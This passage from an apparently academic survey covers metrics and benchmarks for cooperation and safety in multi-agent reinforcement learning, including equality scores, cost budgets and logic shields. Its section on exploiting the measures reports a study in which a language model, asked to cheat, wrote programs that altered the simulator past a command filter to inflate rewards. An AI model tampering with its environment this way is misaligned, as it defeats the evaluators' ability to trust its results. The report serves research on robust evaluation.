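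Efficiency was about the same at the beginning of this training run, when the agents wandered harmlessly, as at the end, when they fought. Neither result requires any agent to hold back for the sake of the rest. Efficiency also doesn't measure how evenly the apples are distributed among the agents. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag, and it guarded its own territory and collected more apples than the others.

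Sustainability measures when agents collect rewards but not how many they collect. In the experiments in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a large language model writes a program that controls all ten agents in a game, sees the results and revises the program. In one game, Gathering, apples reappear on a fixed timer. The best programs had an efficiency of 4.59 and a sustainability of 502.7. A simple learning algorithm that Gallego ran for comparison had a slightly higher sustainability, 508.2, but an efficiency of only 0.77. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that collect apples at a constant rate have an average collection time of about 500, whether the rate is high or low.

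Peace is at its maximum, n, whenever no agent is tagged out, so agents that stand still for the whole episode score the same as agents that share the apples. The measure also applies only to environments where agents can remove one another.

### Where the equality score breaks down

Papers scale the Gini coefficient differently. Perolat and colleagues divide by 2n times the total return. If one agent takes everything, this gives an equality of 1/n, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.2 for five. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, divide by 2(n − 1) times the total instead, so that a single agent with everything gives an equality of 0 in a group of any size. One can convert between the two:

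```
1 − E (Wei)  =  n/(n − 1) × (1 − E (Perolat))
```

The difference is largest in small groups. For two agents, Wei and colleagues report an equality of 0.06 for one method they tested, which would be 0.53 on Perolat and colleagues' scale. In the public goods game with three cooperators, the two versions give 0.84 and 0.87.

Negative returns cause a worse problem. Economists apply the Gini coefficient mostly to incomes, which are rarely negative, but many games issue penalties. In Altmann and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. The total is then −3, and the formula gives

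```
E = 1 − (3 + 3) / (2 × 2 × (−3)) = 1.5
```

The most unequal outcome in the game thus scores higher than perfect equality. Adding 3 to every payoff does not change any player's incentives, but it lowers the score for this outcome from 1.5 to 0.5.

When some returns are positive and others negative, their total can be close to zero, and the score can then take almost any value. For example, returns of 6 and −5 give a score of −4.5, while returns of 5 and −6, which are just as far apart, give 6.5. Returns of 5 and −5 give no score because the formula divides by their total, which is zero.

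This happened in Gallego's other game, Cleanup, where an orchard's apples regrow only if agents keep a nearby river clean. An agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam and 50 each time another agent's penalty beam hits it. The first programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for this game had equality scores between −15.9 and 1.00, averaging −3.06. Such an average is a poor measure of typical fairness, because one run with a total near zero can outweigh all the others.

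A valid equality score of 1 can occur even when every agent does badly. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a Cleanup result in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00, but efficiency was −2.87, which is an average return of −287 per agent for ten agents over 1,000 steps.

One alternative is to report the return of the worst-off agent, which has a clear meaning whether returns are positive or negative. In the Cleanup example, this would have revealed the disaster. But it ignores the other agents' returns. In the public goods game, the worst-off player gets 1 both when nobody invests and when two players do, although welfare is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. With a small group, the simplest solution is to list every agent's average return so readers can calculate whichever score they prefer.

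Such averages can also hide inequality, depending on the period they cover. Suppose one of two agents gets a return of 10 and the other 0, and they swap places in the next episode. The equality score is 0.5 in each episode, but 1 when calculated from each agent's average return over both episodes. The score based on averages is appropriate if the same two agents play many episodes, and the per-episode score is appropriate if each episode stands for a separate encounter.

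### Who does the work

Returns show who benefits, but two agents can have equal returns although only one of them works. Wei and colleagues measure work separately. They choose an action that counts as labour, which in Cleanup is firing the cleaning beam, and let Lᵢ be the number of steps in which agent i performs it. From this they calculate a contribution measure C and a measure M of how evenly the agents divide the labour:

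```
C = (1/T) Σᵢ Lᵢ
M = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(n − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ)
```

M is 0 when one agent does all the work and 1 when everyone does the same amount. In a single round of the public goods game, if investing counts as work, M is 0.5 with three cooperators and 0 with one. M is undefined when nobody works.

Wei and colleagues tested two agents in a difficult version of Cleanup where the beam failed half the time. Their own method, which trains agents to value both the other's return and a fair split, had a C of 0.30, close to the 0.28 of a rival method that trains both agents on their average reward. But M was 0.74 for their method and 0 for the rival, because under the rival method one agent did all the cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples. The more even division also produced more in this environment, with an efficiency of 0.31 against 0.18.

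The rival method's result also shows why a paper should state which rewards its scores use. During training, both agents received the same average reward, so an equality score based on those rewards would have been 1. Wei and colleagues' figure of 0.06 is based on the rewards the environment gave each agent. If a method has agents trade or share rewards, the scores before and after the exchange can differ just as much, and both may be worth reporting.

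A low M isn't always a problem. If one robot is built for cleaning and another for carrying, making each do half of both jobs wastes their abilities, and the group may be better off if the robots specialise and share the rewards. We can use M to identify an agent that works for everyone else's benefit, but we need the agent's return to tell whether it gained from the arrangement.

### How good was possible, and how hard was it?

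A social welfare of 9.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the game. One solution is to divide it by the highest welfare that any joint policy could achieve. In the public goods game at f = 2.5, three cooperators achieve 9.5 / 12.5, or 76% of the maximum.

This figure depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The five players start with one coin each, so they achieve 40% even if nobody invests. If each had one more coin that could not be invested, three cooperators would achieve 14.5 / 17.5, or 83%. The share of the possible improvement that the players obtained is a more informative measure. They would have 5 coins without cooperation, and they gained 4.5 out of a possible 7.5, or 60%. Adding coins that cannot be invested does not change this percentage.

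In a grid world, usually nobody knows the maximum. A tester can use the best result found so far instead, but a later result can exceed it. In Gallego's second paper, the best hand-designed set-up with the Gemini 3.1 Pro model reached an efficiency of 2.70 in Cleanup. An automated search for better set-ups then reached 3.20, so the earlier result fell from 100% of the best known to 84%.

Neither percentage measures how hard it was to get the agents to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring this with a game's self-interest level. They imagine that, before play begins, the agents commit to giving one another fixed shares of their future rewards. The more an agent receives from the others' rewards, the more reason it has to help them. The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while the action best for the group is still best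 for each of them, whatever the others do.

In the public goods game, the calculation is short. Let each of n players keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. A player who invests loses 1 − f/n before any transfers and bears a share s of that loss. Each of the other players gains f/n and passes on part of it, and these parts add up to (1 − s) × f/n. The investor's income therefore changes by

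```
s × (f/n − 1) + (1 − s) × f/n  =  f/n − s
```

Investing is at least as good as keeping the coin when s is at most f/n. For five players and f = 2.5, the self-interest level is therefore 0.5, so players can keep half their rewards and must give away the rest. With 50 players and the same f, it is 0.05, and they must give away 95%. Willis and colleagues distinguish this symmetrical level, where everyone gives away the same share, from a general level that allows unequal transfers. Unequal transfers don't help here, because averaging the condition over all players shows that the mean share kept can't exceed f/n. They do help in other games. Willis and colleagues also found that cooperation doesn't always become harder to achieve as the number of players grows.

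The self-interest level is a property of the game, so it doesn't depend on how often the agents cooperate. It is useful for comparing results from different games. A cooperation rate of 60% is more impressive in the 50-player game than in the five-player game, because selfish learners have much less reason to invest there. A low self-interest level makes cooperation more impressive, but it doesn't make the outcome any better for the players.

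### Actions, events and intentions

The designer of a matrix game labels one action cooperative, but agents in a grid world mostly move left, right, up and down, and none of these moves is cooperative in itself. An agent that steps towards a stag might be joining a hunt or heading for a hare behind it. Researchers therefore count events such as joint hunts, in which two agents reach the stag together. This count includes pairs that meet at the stag by accident and leaves out an agent that waits beside it for a partner that never comes. The waiting agent may have learned a more cooperative policy than the agents in those pairs, but it is counted only if a partner joins it.

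Du and colleagues found that researchers use many measures specific to one task, including the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup and the share of coins of an agent's own colour in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Altmann and colleagues measure cooperation in this game by the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour. If this share is p, total welfare is

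```
W = (number of coins collected) × (2p − 1)
```

Two agents that collect 20 coins, 90% of them matching (p = 0.9), have a welfare of 16. Two slower agents that collect 10 coins with p = 1 have a welfare of 10, so the group with the higher cooperation score is worse off. Altmann and colleagues had a good reason not to rely on welfare, because their experiments changed the size of the rewards during training, so totals from different stages weren't comparable. The share of matching coins doesn't have this problem, but it should appear next to the number of coins collected.

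Researchers must also choose whether to count what agents attempt or what they achieve. Wei and colleagues' contribution measure counts every step in which an agent uses the cleaning beam, even if the beam fails or there is nothing to clean, so an agent firing at clean water would count as a contributor. Counting the waste removed would exclude that agent, but would also give less credit to one whose beam kept failing through no fault of its own. Wei and colleagues partly address this by also reporting efficiency divided by C, the group's reward per unit of labour. They classify a policy as a cleaner if it uses the beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode and as a free rider otherwise. Because 49 and 50 uses fall into different classes, readers need the underlying counts to judge whether a difference between methods is substantial.

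None of these counts shows what an agent was trying to do. The random agents at the start of Perolat and colleagues' experiment left plenty of apples for others only because they hadn't yet learned to find them. One way to test for restraint is to change the situation, for example by putting more apples within an agent's reach, and see whether it still leaves some.

### Can agents exploit the measures?

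A measure that works as a description may stop working once someone optimises it. Gallego's first paper offers some evidence on this by comparing language models given only the average reward with models also given the four measures of Perolat and colleagues. In Cleanup, the additional feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality from 0.13 to 0.54. Gallego's explanation is that the same low reward can have opposite causes, so the reward alone doesn't show which correction to make. With too few cleaners, pollution stops the apples growing, and sustainability is low. With too many, cleaning loses more reward than it produces, and equality is low because the cleaners bear that loss while others harvest.

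Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a study of simulated trading, overstate Gallego's results when they say he found that agents exploit the definitions of these measures without improving actual welfare. Gallego found no evidence of cheating in the ordinary experiments. In a separate test, he asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat, and it wrote five programs that did so by altering the simulator. The programs had access to the live simulation, and a filter that blocked dangerous commands didn't stop them from changing the positions of agents or the number of apples.

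In the most striking case, one agent's program created new apples at every step while the other nine agents simply walked to the nearest apple. The cheating agent's return rose from 17 to 999. Efficiency reached 5.99, more than twice the average of the best honest programs, and sustainability rose too. Both measures were calculated correctly, since the agents did collect those apples in the altered simulation, but the assumption that they were still playing Cleanup was false. No change to either definition would fix this, but preventing programs from writing to the simulator would, and Gallego suggests giving them read-only access.

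The lack of cheating in the ordinary experiments is only weak evidence that the measures are safe to optimise, because Gallego ran each configuration just three times and instructed the models to maximise reward, with the social measures provided as background information.

The second paper comes closer to a direct test. An AI agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper code of the model that wrote the programs, and kept the changes that raised one chosen measure. When it maximised efficiency in Cleanup with Gemini, efficiency reached 3.20 and equality 0.55. When it maximised the worst-off agent's return, that return reached 290, with efficiency at 3.16 and equality at 0.98. The AI agent added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, only in the runs with this second goal. A nearly equal outcome was therefore possible with efficiency only about 1% lower, but the search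 for efficiency alone didn't find it. Even without cheating, a group can score well on the measure being optimised and still do poorly on another.

### When a high cooperation rate means a good outcome

Suppose that the factor in the five-player game is 0.5 instead of 2.5, so that investing a coin destroys half of it. If everyone invests, each player gets 0.5 and welfare is 2.5, compared with 5 if everyone keeps their coins. Yet the cooperation rate is 100%, equality is 1, the labour is evenly divided, and the players would satisfy a constraint that required them always to cooperate.

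The welfare formula shows when this happens. Each additional cooperator changes welfare by f − 1, a gain of 1.5 at f = 2.5 and a loss of 0.5 at f = 0.5. A higher cooperation rate therefore means higher welfare when f is above 1 and lower welfare when f is below 1. A cooperation score that a shield computes from its own norm has the same limitation, because it measures only how well the agents follow the norm, not whether the norm benefits them.

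In many environments, the effect of adding a cooperator depends on how many there already are. Cleanup requires some cleaners, but beyond a certain number each additional one lowers the group's welfare, as in the group where everyone cleaned and nobody ate. More cleaning is therefore an improvement only while there are too few cleaners. A tester can find the point where extra cleaners stop helping by fixing their number at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and measuring welfare each time. The resulting curve describes a particular group in a particular environment, and it may change when agents meet unfamiliar partners.

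Even when cooperation raises welfare, the cooperators may not benefit. At f = 2.5, a single cooperator (a cooperation rate of 20%) raises welfare from 5 to 6.5, but its own return falls from 1 to 0.5. Three cooperators (60%) also raise welfare, and each gets 1.5, which is more than if nobody had invested but still less than the defectors get.

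## What makes a good benchmark for safety and cooperation together?

A benchmark that tests safety and cooperation together needs a cost separate from reward, so that a violation is recorded even when it increases reward. It also needs agents with different rewards, so that helping the group can be against an agent's own interest. Suites built for safety research usually have the separate cost but give all agents the same reward, while suites built around social dilemmas have different rewards but no separate cost.

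### Safety suites

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo to test their constrained methods. The suite uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, which all receive the same reward. In one version of its cheetah task, each step too close to a wall incurs a cost. Ji and colleagues also divide robots among agents in the multi-agent tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, but they set a speed limit. The robot earns more reward by running faster and incurs a cost while it exceeds the limit. In another of their environments, agents control two robotic hands that have to handle a falling ball.

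A robot whose parts are controlled by different agents tests coordination, but no agent can gain at another's expense. Speed is also a property of the whole robot. If the environment counts speeding as a violation by every agent, either all agents are in violation or none are, so the safety rate and the episode violation rate always add up to 100%.

In particle worlds, each agent has its own body, usually a disc that moves towards a target on a flat surface, so one agent can be safe while another isn't. The original tasks reward teamwork and have no constraints. Researchers have added a cost for collisions, as in the Def-MARL study described earlier, where the agents minimise a joint task cost and no violation is acceptable.

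Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced LaMaSafe in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. Its constraints are instructions in ordinary language, such as to avoid collisions and blue hazard zones. The suite has a grid world with lava, water and grass, a physics simulation with hazards and fragile vases, and a highway where five learning cars drive among five others under rules from the UK Highway Code. All three use a team reward. The agents learn from costs that language models predict, but Wang and colleagues score them on the true costs, so prediction errors can't improve the score. A budget in predicted cost also differs from one in true cost, because the predicted cost is zero if a model finds no violation and otherwise a number for how well the situation matches the rule. If that number is 0.4 for each violation, a budget of 2 in predicted cost allows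 five true violations.

A researcher can also add a cost to an existing benchmark. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, did this with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents command allied units against a scripted enemy in a computer game. Their cost is based on the units the team loses, and they acknowledge that it is not a standard part of the benchmark.

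CRAX, a fast safety suite (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), has eight tasks, each with a single agent controlling the robot. The paper's overview of 21 reinforcement-learning benchmarks lists two as multi-agent, JaxMARL and VMAS, and marks both as having no focus on safety.

### Social-dilemma suites

Melting Pot consists of dozens of grid worlds that combine cooperation, competition and social norms. Agents see these worlds as images and are tested in populations, where they can meet partners they did not train with. Pant and Yu (2026) consider it the closest benchmark to their own, *Coopetition-Gym v1*, which has twenty games about relationships that mix cooperation and competition. They fitted four of these games to real cases, including the partnership between Samsung and Sony in LCD panels. In Coopetition-Gym, an agent's action is a single number, and explicit formulas give the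 payoffs.

Coopetition-Gym can run the same game with three kinds of reward. Agents receive their own payoffs in the private mode and pursue a common objective in the cooperative mode. The integrated mode lies between the two and uses a matrix of how strongly each agent depends on the others. By switching modes, a tester can check whether a method that ranks first among teammates also ranks first among rivals. The design has only two layers, payoffs and rewards, so when an agent harms a partner, the partner's payoff falls but no constraint violation is recorded.

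In both Cleanup and the commons game, an agent hit by another's beam earns less, but its return alone doesn't show whether it was attacked or foraged poorly.

Markov Stag-Hunt comes closer to testing both safety and cooperation. It is a grid world in which agents with separate rewards hunt stags together or harvest plants alone. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to test constraints that promote hunting together. But the safety score is defined by the agents' shields rather than by the environment, so the unshielded agents in the two-agent comparison have no safety score. Because each shield defined safety differently, agents under the weak and strong shields scored almost the same (0.96 and 0.95), even though those under the strong shield killed six times as many stags.

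| Suite | Agents | Rewards | What incurs a cost | Budget | What testers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Several, controlling one robot | Shared | For example, being too close to a wall | One per agent and cost | Return, cost |
| Safety-Gymnasium speed tasks | Several, controlling one robot | Shared | Exceeding a speed limit | Commonly 25 | Return, cost |
| Modified particle worlds (Def-MARL) | 3 or more | Shared | Collisions | Zero at every step | Task cost, safety rate |
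| LaMaSafe | 2 in the grid example, 5 on the highway | Shared | Breaking the written rule | Set by the user | Return, true violations |
| StarCraft with casualty cost | A team of units | Shared | Losing allied units | Zero or a chosen limit | Win rate, cost |
| Markov Stag-Hunt | 2 to 5 | Separate | Nothing | None | Stags, plants, return, shield's safety score |
| Melting Pot | Varies by world | Mostly separate | Nothing | None | Return, including with unfamiliar partners |
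| Coopetition-Gym | 2 or more | Three modes | Nothing | None | Return, compared with reference policies |

None of the suites in the table combines separate rewards with a cost from the environment, though suites outside the table may. Individual experiments have come close. In the corridor task from the early work on hard shields, for instance, each agent earns its own reward and must not collide with the other.

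### A small game that tests both

A very simple environment can have both features. For example, two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and each either goes or waits. If both go, they scrape past each other, and each incurs a cost of 1. The table lists the row player's reward first.

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 2, 2 (cost 1 each) | 5, 1 |
| Wait | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Going earns a car more whether the other car goes (2 instead of 1) or waits (5 instead of 0), so two selfish learners that ignore the cost will both go and collide every time. With a budget of zero, they must never both go. If both always wait, they meet the budget, but social welfare is 0. If the same car always gives way, welfare is 6, but one car gets 5 and the other 1. If they take turns, welfare is still 6 and each averages 3. Measuring cost identifies the colliding pair, measuring welfare identifies the pair that always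 waits, and measuring equality distinguishes a fixed order from taking turns.

If both cars instead receive the sum of the two rewards, they get 4 when both go and 6 when only one does. The reward now favours the safe outcome by itself, and a learner that ignores the cost can still learn to avoid collisions. Suppose, more generally, that each car adds w times the other's reward to its own. When the other car goes, waiting is better if

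```
1 + 5w > 2 + 2w,   that is,   w > 1/3
```

The constraint is therefore needed to prevent collisions between selfish cars, but not between cars that give enough weight to each other's rewards. A safety suite with a shared reward can test a constraint only if the unsafe outcome gives the team a higher reward than the safe one.

One could adapt a larger world in the same way, for example by assigning a cost each time an agent in the commons game tags another. The constraint would conflict with the agents' rewards, and perhaps also with the good of the group, since Perolat and colleagues' agents harvested less sustainably when they couldn't tag. A method could then record no safety violations while its agents exhaust the apples.

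### Does obeying the constraint cost anything?

If the best policy for reward already satisfies the constraint, a method that ignores costs will look as safe as one designed to limit them. A tester can check for this by training a method that ignores costs first. Tomilin and colleagues include one in their comparisons, and they design their tasks so that earning a high reward typically incurs more cost. Each task also has three levels, and most existing methods should manage the lowest. In one task, the constraint itself gets harder because a spider-like robot has to keep one more leg off the ground at each level.

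Whether reward and constraint conflict can depend on how low the cost already is. In one StarCraft task, Shmueli and Shperberg trained agents with cost and reward weighted equally. These agents incurred less than half the cost of agents trained without regard to cost, and they won more often, probably because surviving units can keep fighting. When cost was weighted five times as heavily, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. A generous casualty limit in this task would therefore mostly test how well the agents fight. The trade-off appears only when the limit is so strict that the team has to give up victories to meet it.

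In LaMaSafe's grid world, one can calculate the price of caution directly. An agent that finds its ball at step t of a 300-step episode earns

```
3 × max(0.1, 1 − t/300)
```

Each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.01 points, so walking 30 extra steps around the lava lowers it by 0.3 of a possible 3 points. After step 270 the reward stays at 0.3, so an agent that would arrive after that can take a detour without losing reward, as long as it arrives before the episode ends.

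The reward in LaMaSafe's physics simulation has a different problem. At every step, an agent's reward is minus its distance from its goal, and the goal moves once the agent reaches it. An agent that stops just short of its goal keeps a reward near zero, while one that arrives is then far from the next goal and gets a lower reward. Unless the software also adds a bonus for arriving, agents that never complete the task could get the highest return. They would also have fewer chances to hit anything, so they could look both successful and safe.

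### Equilibria as reference points

In a game with known equilibria, a tester can distinguish agents that failed to learn from agents that learned what their rewards encourage. In the five-player public goods game described earlier, for example, agents that all keep their coins may have learned well. Coopetition-Gym provides seven reference policies from game theory and 101 that always cooperate to a fixed degree. These policies are points of comparison, not upper limits. Pant and Yu report that adaptive sequences of actions can exceed the game-theoretic references.

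The reference point has to fit the game the agents play. In Chatterji and Acar's public goods game, the factor f varies randomly between rounds, with a standard deviation of 1. With two players, selfish agents would never invest if f always equalled its average of 1.5. But f exceeds 2 in about 31% of rounds, and investing then raises the investor's own payoff. An agent that observes f and invests in 31% of rounds may therefore be entirely selfish. The unshielded agents in these experiments learned to respond to f in this way.

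Small changes to a game can also create new equilibria. In Centipede, two players take turns to stop or continue, and a pot grows after each round. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If nobody stops, they split the final pot equally. Suppose the pot starts at 2 and grows by 1 each round for six rounds. At the last turn, stopping yields 0.5 more than continuing. The other player expects this and does better by stopping one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first turn. The first player therefore stops at once and gets 2, while the other gets 0. If neither had stopped, each would have received 4.

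If the pot instead grows by 2, as in Chatterji and Acar's example, and the players split it after its last increase, the last player gets the same from either choice. Continuing to the end then becomes an equilibrium too, and the game resembles Stag-Hunt, where cooperation can sustain itself. If one paper reports more cooperation in this version than another reports in the first, it may have a better method or just an easier game.

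### More players in the same space

Adding agents has different effects in different suites. In the divided-robot tasks, it leaves each agent with fewer joints of the same robot to control. In a grid world, each additional agent takes up space and competes for resources. Chatterji and Acar tested Markov Stag-Hunt with 2, 3, 4 and 5 agents while keeping the grid, the number of stags and plants, and the episode length fixed. Going from 2 agents to 5 reduces the number of plants per agent by 60% and raises the number of pairs that can meet from 1 to 10.

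In the larger groups, shielded agents cooperated more, but reward per agent tended to fall. Chatterji and Acar attribute the fall to the fixed resources. Crowding could also explain part of the rise in cooperation. If each of the other agents is independently next to a particular stag 10% of the time, an agent that arrives there finds a partner 10% of the time in a group of two and about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) of the time in a group of five, even though no agent's policy has changed. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, since the unshielded agents avoided cooperation at every group size, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of what the shielded agents learned.

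A tester can instead enlarge the world in proportion to the group. If two agents have 100 cells, 2 stags and 10 plants, five would have 250 cells, 5 stags and 25 plants. This keeps density constant, as in the Def-MARL study, but the grid's sides become about 1.6 times as long, so an agent can explore a smaller share of it in an episode of the same length. It's useful to run both versions, because if cooperation rises with group size in the fixed world but not in the enlarged one, crowding is the likely reason.

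Adding players to a matrix game can change their incentives, even though there is no space to crowd. Chatterji and Acar use an average multiplication factor, f, of 2.5 in public goods games with both two and five players. On average, an invested coin returns 0.5 coins to the investor with five players but 1.25 with two, so the two-player game poses no dilemma. A tester who changes the number of players can hold either the investor's loss or the group's gain per coin constant, but not both. For example, setting f to 1.2 for two players and 3 for five keeps the investor's return at 0.6, but the group's net gain per coin, f − 1, rises from 0.2 to 2.

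Larger groups can also make a learning algorithm unstable. Pant and Yu found that some methods broke down early in training on games with many agents. To isolate the cause, they varied the learning rate of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Without such a check, readers could mistake a numerical failure for a failure to cooperate.

### How large should the budget be?

A budget that is too generous constrains no one, and one that is too strict makes every method fail. Before comparing methods, a tester can check that a learner that ignores the constraint exceeds the budget and that at least one known policy completes the task within it. Many budgets can pass both checks, and researchers disagree about how to choose among them.

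In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept positive budgets for soft constraints such as battery use, but not where a violation is catastrophic, because even one such failure is unacceptable. They also argue that using a positive budget confuses the problem's definition with a setting that researchers tune. As evidence, they compared ten existing methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with budgets of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, the larger budget made the methods considerably less safe without much gain in reward. On the harder tasks, it raised reward modestly and clearly reduced safety.

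The choice of cost budget can determine whether a policy counts as safe. On a navigation task with many hazards, policies trained with Wagner and colleagues' method had a mean cost of 18. They completed 68% of episodes without a violation, and the unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 56. These policies would meet the budget of 25 that is common in Safety-Gymnasium, but they fail the zero-cost requirement that Wagner and colleagues set.

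Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, instead scale the budget with the difficulty of the task. They use 5 for three running tasks, 20, 35 and 40 for increasingly difficult navigation tasks, and 0.1 for driving. They don't discuss the objection to positive budgets. Their purpose is also different, because they study methods that infer a constraint from human preferences. The inferred constraint can be too cautious or too lax, and a positive budget reveals both kinds of error.

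On the task with a budget of 20, one earlier method had a cost of 8.2 and a return of 5.8, another had a cost of 27.0 and a return of 24.3, and the new method had a cost of 18.5 and a return of 23.4. A requirement of zero cost would have failed all three and hidden the difference between the first method's excessive caution and the second's excessive risk. But with a budget of 30, the second method would have passed and had the highest return of the three. Scaling budgets to difficulty therefore depends a good deal on the designer's judgement, and if the designer bases budgets on what current methods can achieve, those methods will count as safe.

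Both studies used single agents in the experiments described here, but the StarCraft experiments provide some evidence for teams. Shmueli and Shperberg compared their method, which learns partly in a simulator that it builds from experience, with two constrained methods on 24 combinations of a battle and a casualty limit. With equal experience, no method met a limit of zero, so a pass-or-fail score would rate all three the same at that limit. However, the new method had lower constraint costs than both rivals in 23 of the 24 combinations, and it met 5 of the 12 limits above zero. On the speed-limit tasks, all three methods finished within budget, but the new method earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the others.

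A budget of zero also removes the need to decide how to combine the costs of a team's agents, the problem raised earlier. But every method may fail at zero, and any other budget is open to dispute, so a tester can train at several budgets, including zero, and report return and cost for each. Tomilin and colleagues vary the budget in their single-agent tasks to study how much reward is lost under a stricter limit.

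## How does evaluation differ when all agents are constrained and when only some are?

In a symmetric setting, all agents are under the same constraints, so a tester can hold them to one standard and average their results. In an asymmetric setting, agents are under different constraints, or some are under none. An average then mixes agents that had to obey a constraint with agents that didn't, so it can change just because the tester constrained one more agent.

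### Ways in which constraints can be unequal

In the simplest asymmetric case, some agents have no constraints. For example, a company might constrain its own delivery robots but not a competitor's robots on the same pavement.

Agents can also have different budgets. As with equal budgets, an average can hide an agent that exceeds its limit, so the tester has to compare each agent's cost with that agent's budget.

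Equal budgets can affect agents unequally. For example, a speed limit restricts a fast robot but not one too slow to reach it. The penalty weight λ can show this difference. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret its value at the optimum as a price, and a high value means the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep its cost down. If λ settles at zero, the constraint isn't changing the agent's policy, so the agent is in practice unconstrained.

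A third possibility is that agents have different obligations under one common safety rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. The team gets the highest reward when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, and the team can't reach its best outcome. If the second agent instead commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1. The paper's method checks sets of such commitments in advance, and a learning algorithm then picks the set that gives the team the highest reward.

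The agents in this example share an objective, so the second agent loses nothing by committing. If the agents had separate rewards, it might lose something. In the narrow-bridge game described earlier, a car that commits to waiting gets 1 while the other gets 5.

Finally, one agent may move first and the other respond. Suppose one car at the bridge decides first, the other sees its decision, and both are selfish. A constrained car must avoid a collision.

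| Constrained cars | What happens | First car gets | Second car gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both go and collide | 2 | 2 |
| Second only | First goes, second waits | 5 | 1 |
| First only | First waits, second goes | 1 | 5 |
| Both | First goes, second waits | 5 | 1 |

If only the first car is constrained, it has to wait because it knows the second car would go regardless. If both are constrained, the first car can go, which forces the second to wait. The last three rows all have zero violations, so a violation count can't distinguish them. In the last row, the cars have the same constraints but very unequal outcomes. A tester can detect this inequality by reporting returns for each position or by having the cars swap positions.

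The order can also determine which agents' guarantees a shield may rely on. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), an agent may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in a fixed order. In the example with 0s and 1s, the first agent can't assume anything about the other, so it has to choose 0, and the later agent has more freedom. Adalat and colleagues avoid a fixed order by checking all the commitments together.

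### The shields in the main study

Chatterji and Acar tested both symmetric and asymmetric constraints in a study first posted in 2024. They extended the single-agent shields that Yang, Marra and colleagues developed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. Each shielded agent has its own shield, a short logic program that takes in the policy's action probabilities and some facts about the state, such as whether a stag is nearby. The shield calculates how likely each action is to be safe and, as described earlier, multiplies the policy's probability for that action by P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s).

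One can work out how much this improves the policy's estimated safety. If Var is the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the original policy, then

```
P⁺(safe | s) = P(safe | s) + Var / P(safe | s)
```

For the car that crosses or waits with equal probability, the average safety is 0.6 and the variance is 0.16, so the shield raises the average safety to 0.6 + 0.16/0.6, or about 0.87. Because variance is never negative, the shield can't make a policy less safe according to the safety estimates it uses.

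Chatterji and Acar prove a version of this for several agents, showing that the joint policy with shields is at least as safe as the one without. They also claim that it is strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy violates its shield, but this needs a further condition. If all of an agent's actions are equally unsafe, the variance is zero and the reweighting changes nothing, which matters in one of their experiments.

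During training, shielded agents also receive a penalty when their policy's estimated safety is low, so the original policy can itself move towards safer actions. Most experiments use PPO, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, and each result averages five training runs with different seeds.

### Results when every agent has a shield

In Stag-Hunt, Chatterji and Acar compared unshielded agents with agents under two kinds of shield. The pure-cooperation shield marks Hare as unsafe in every round. The mixed-equilibrium shield is meant to keep each agent playing Stag about 60% of the time. The table shows results for the last 50 training episodes, with standard deviations.

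| Agents | Return per round | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 1.99 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Pure-cooperation shield | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Mixed-equilibrium shield | 2.57 ± 0.48 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |

One version of the paper gives 4.00 instead of 5.00 for the second row, but either figure represents the payoff for a joint hunt in every round. The unshielded agents settled on Hare, as expected of learners that start with near-random play.

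The second game is Centipede, described earlier, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or letting a pot grow. In these experiments, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time a player continues. Chatterji and Acar combine one turn from each player into a single step, in which both choose at once, and the game goes on only if both continue. A complete game has 50 steps, or 100 turns, so the pot reaches 1 + 100 × 2 = 201 and each player gets half, 100.5.

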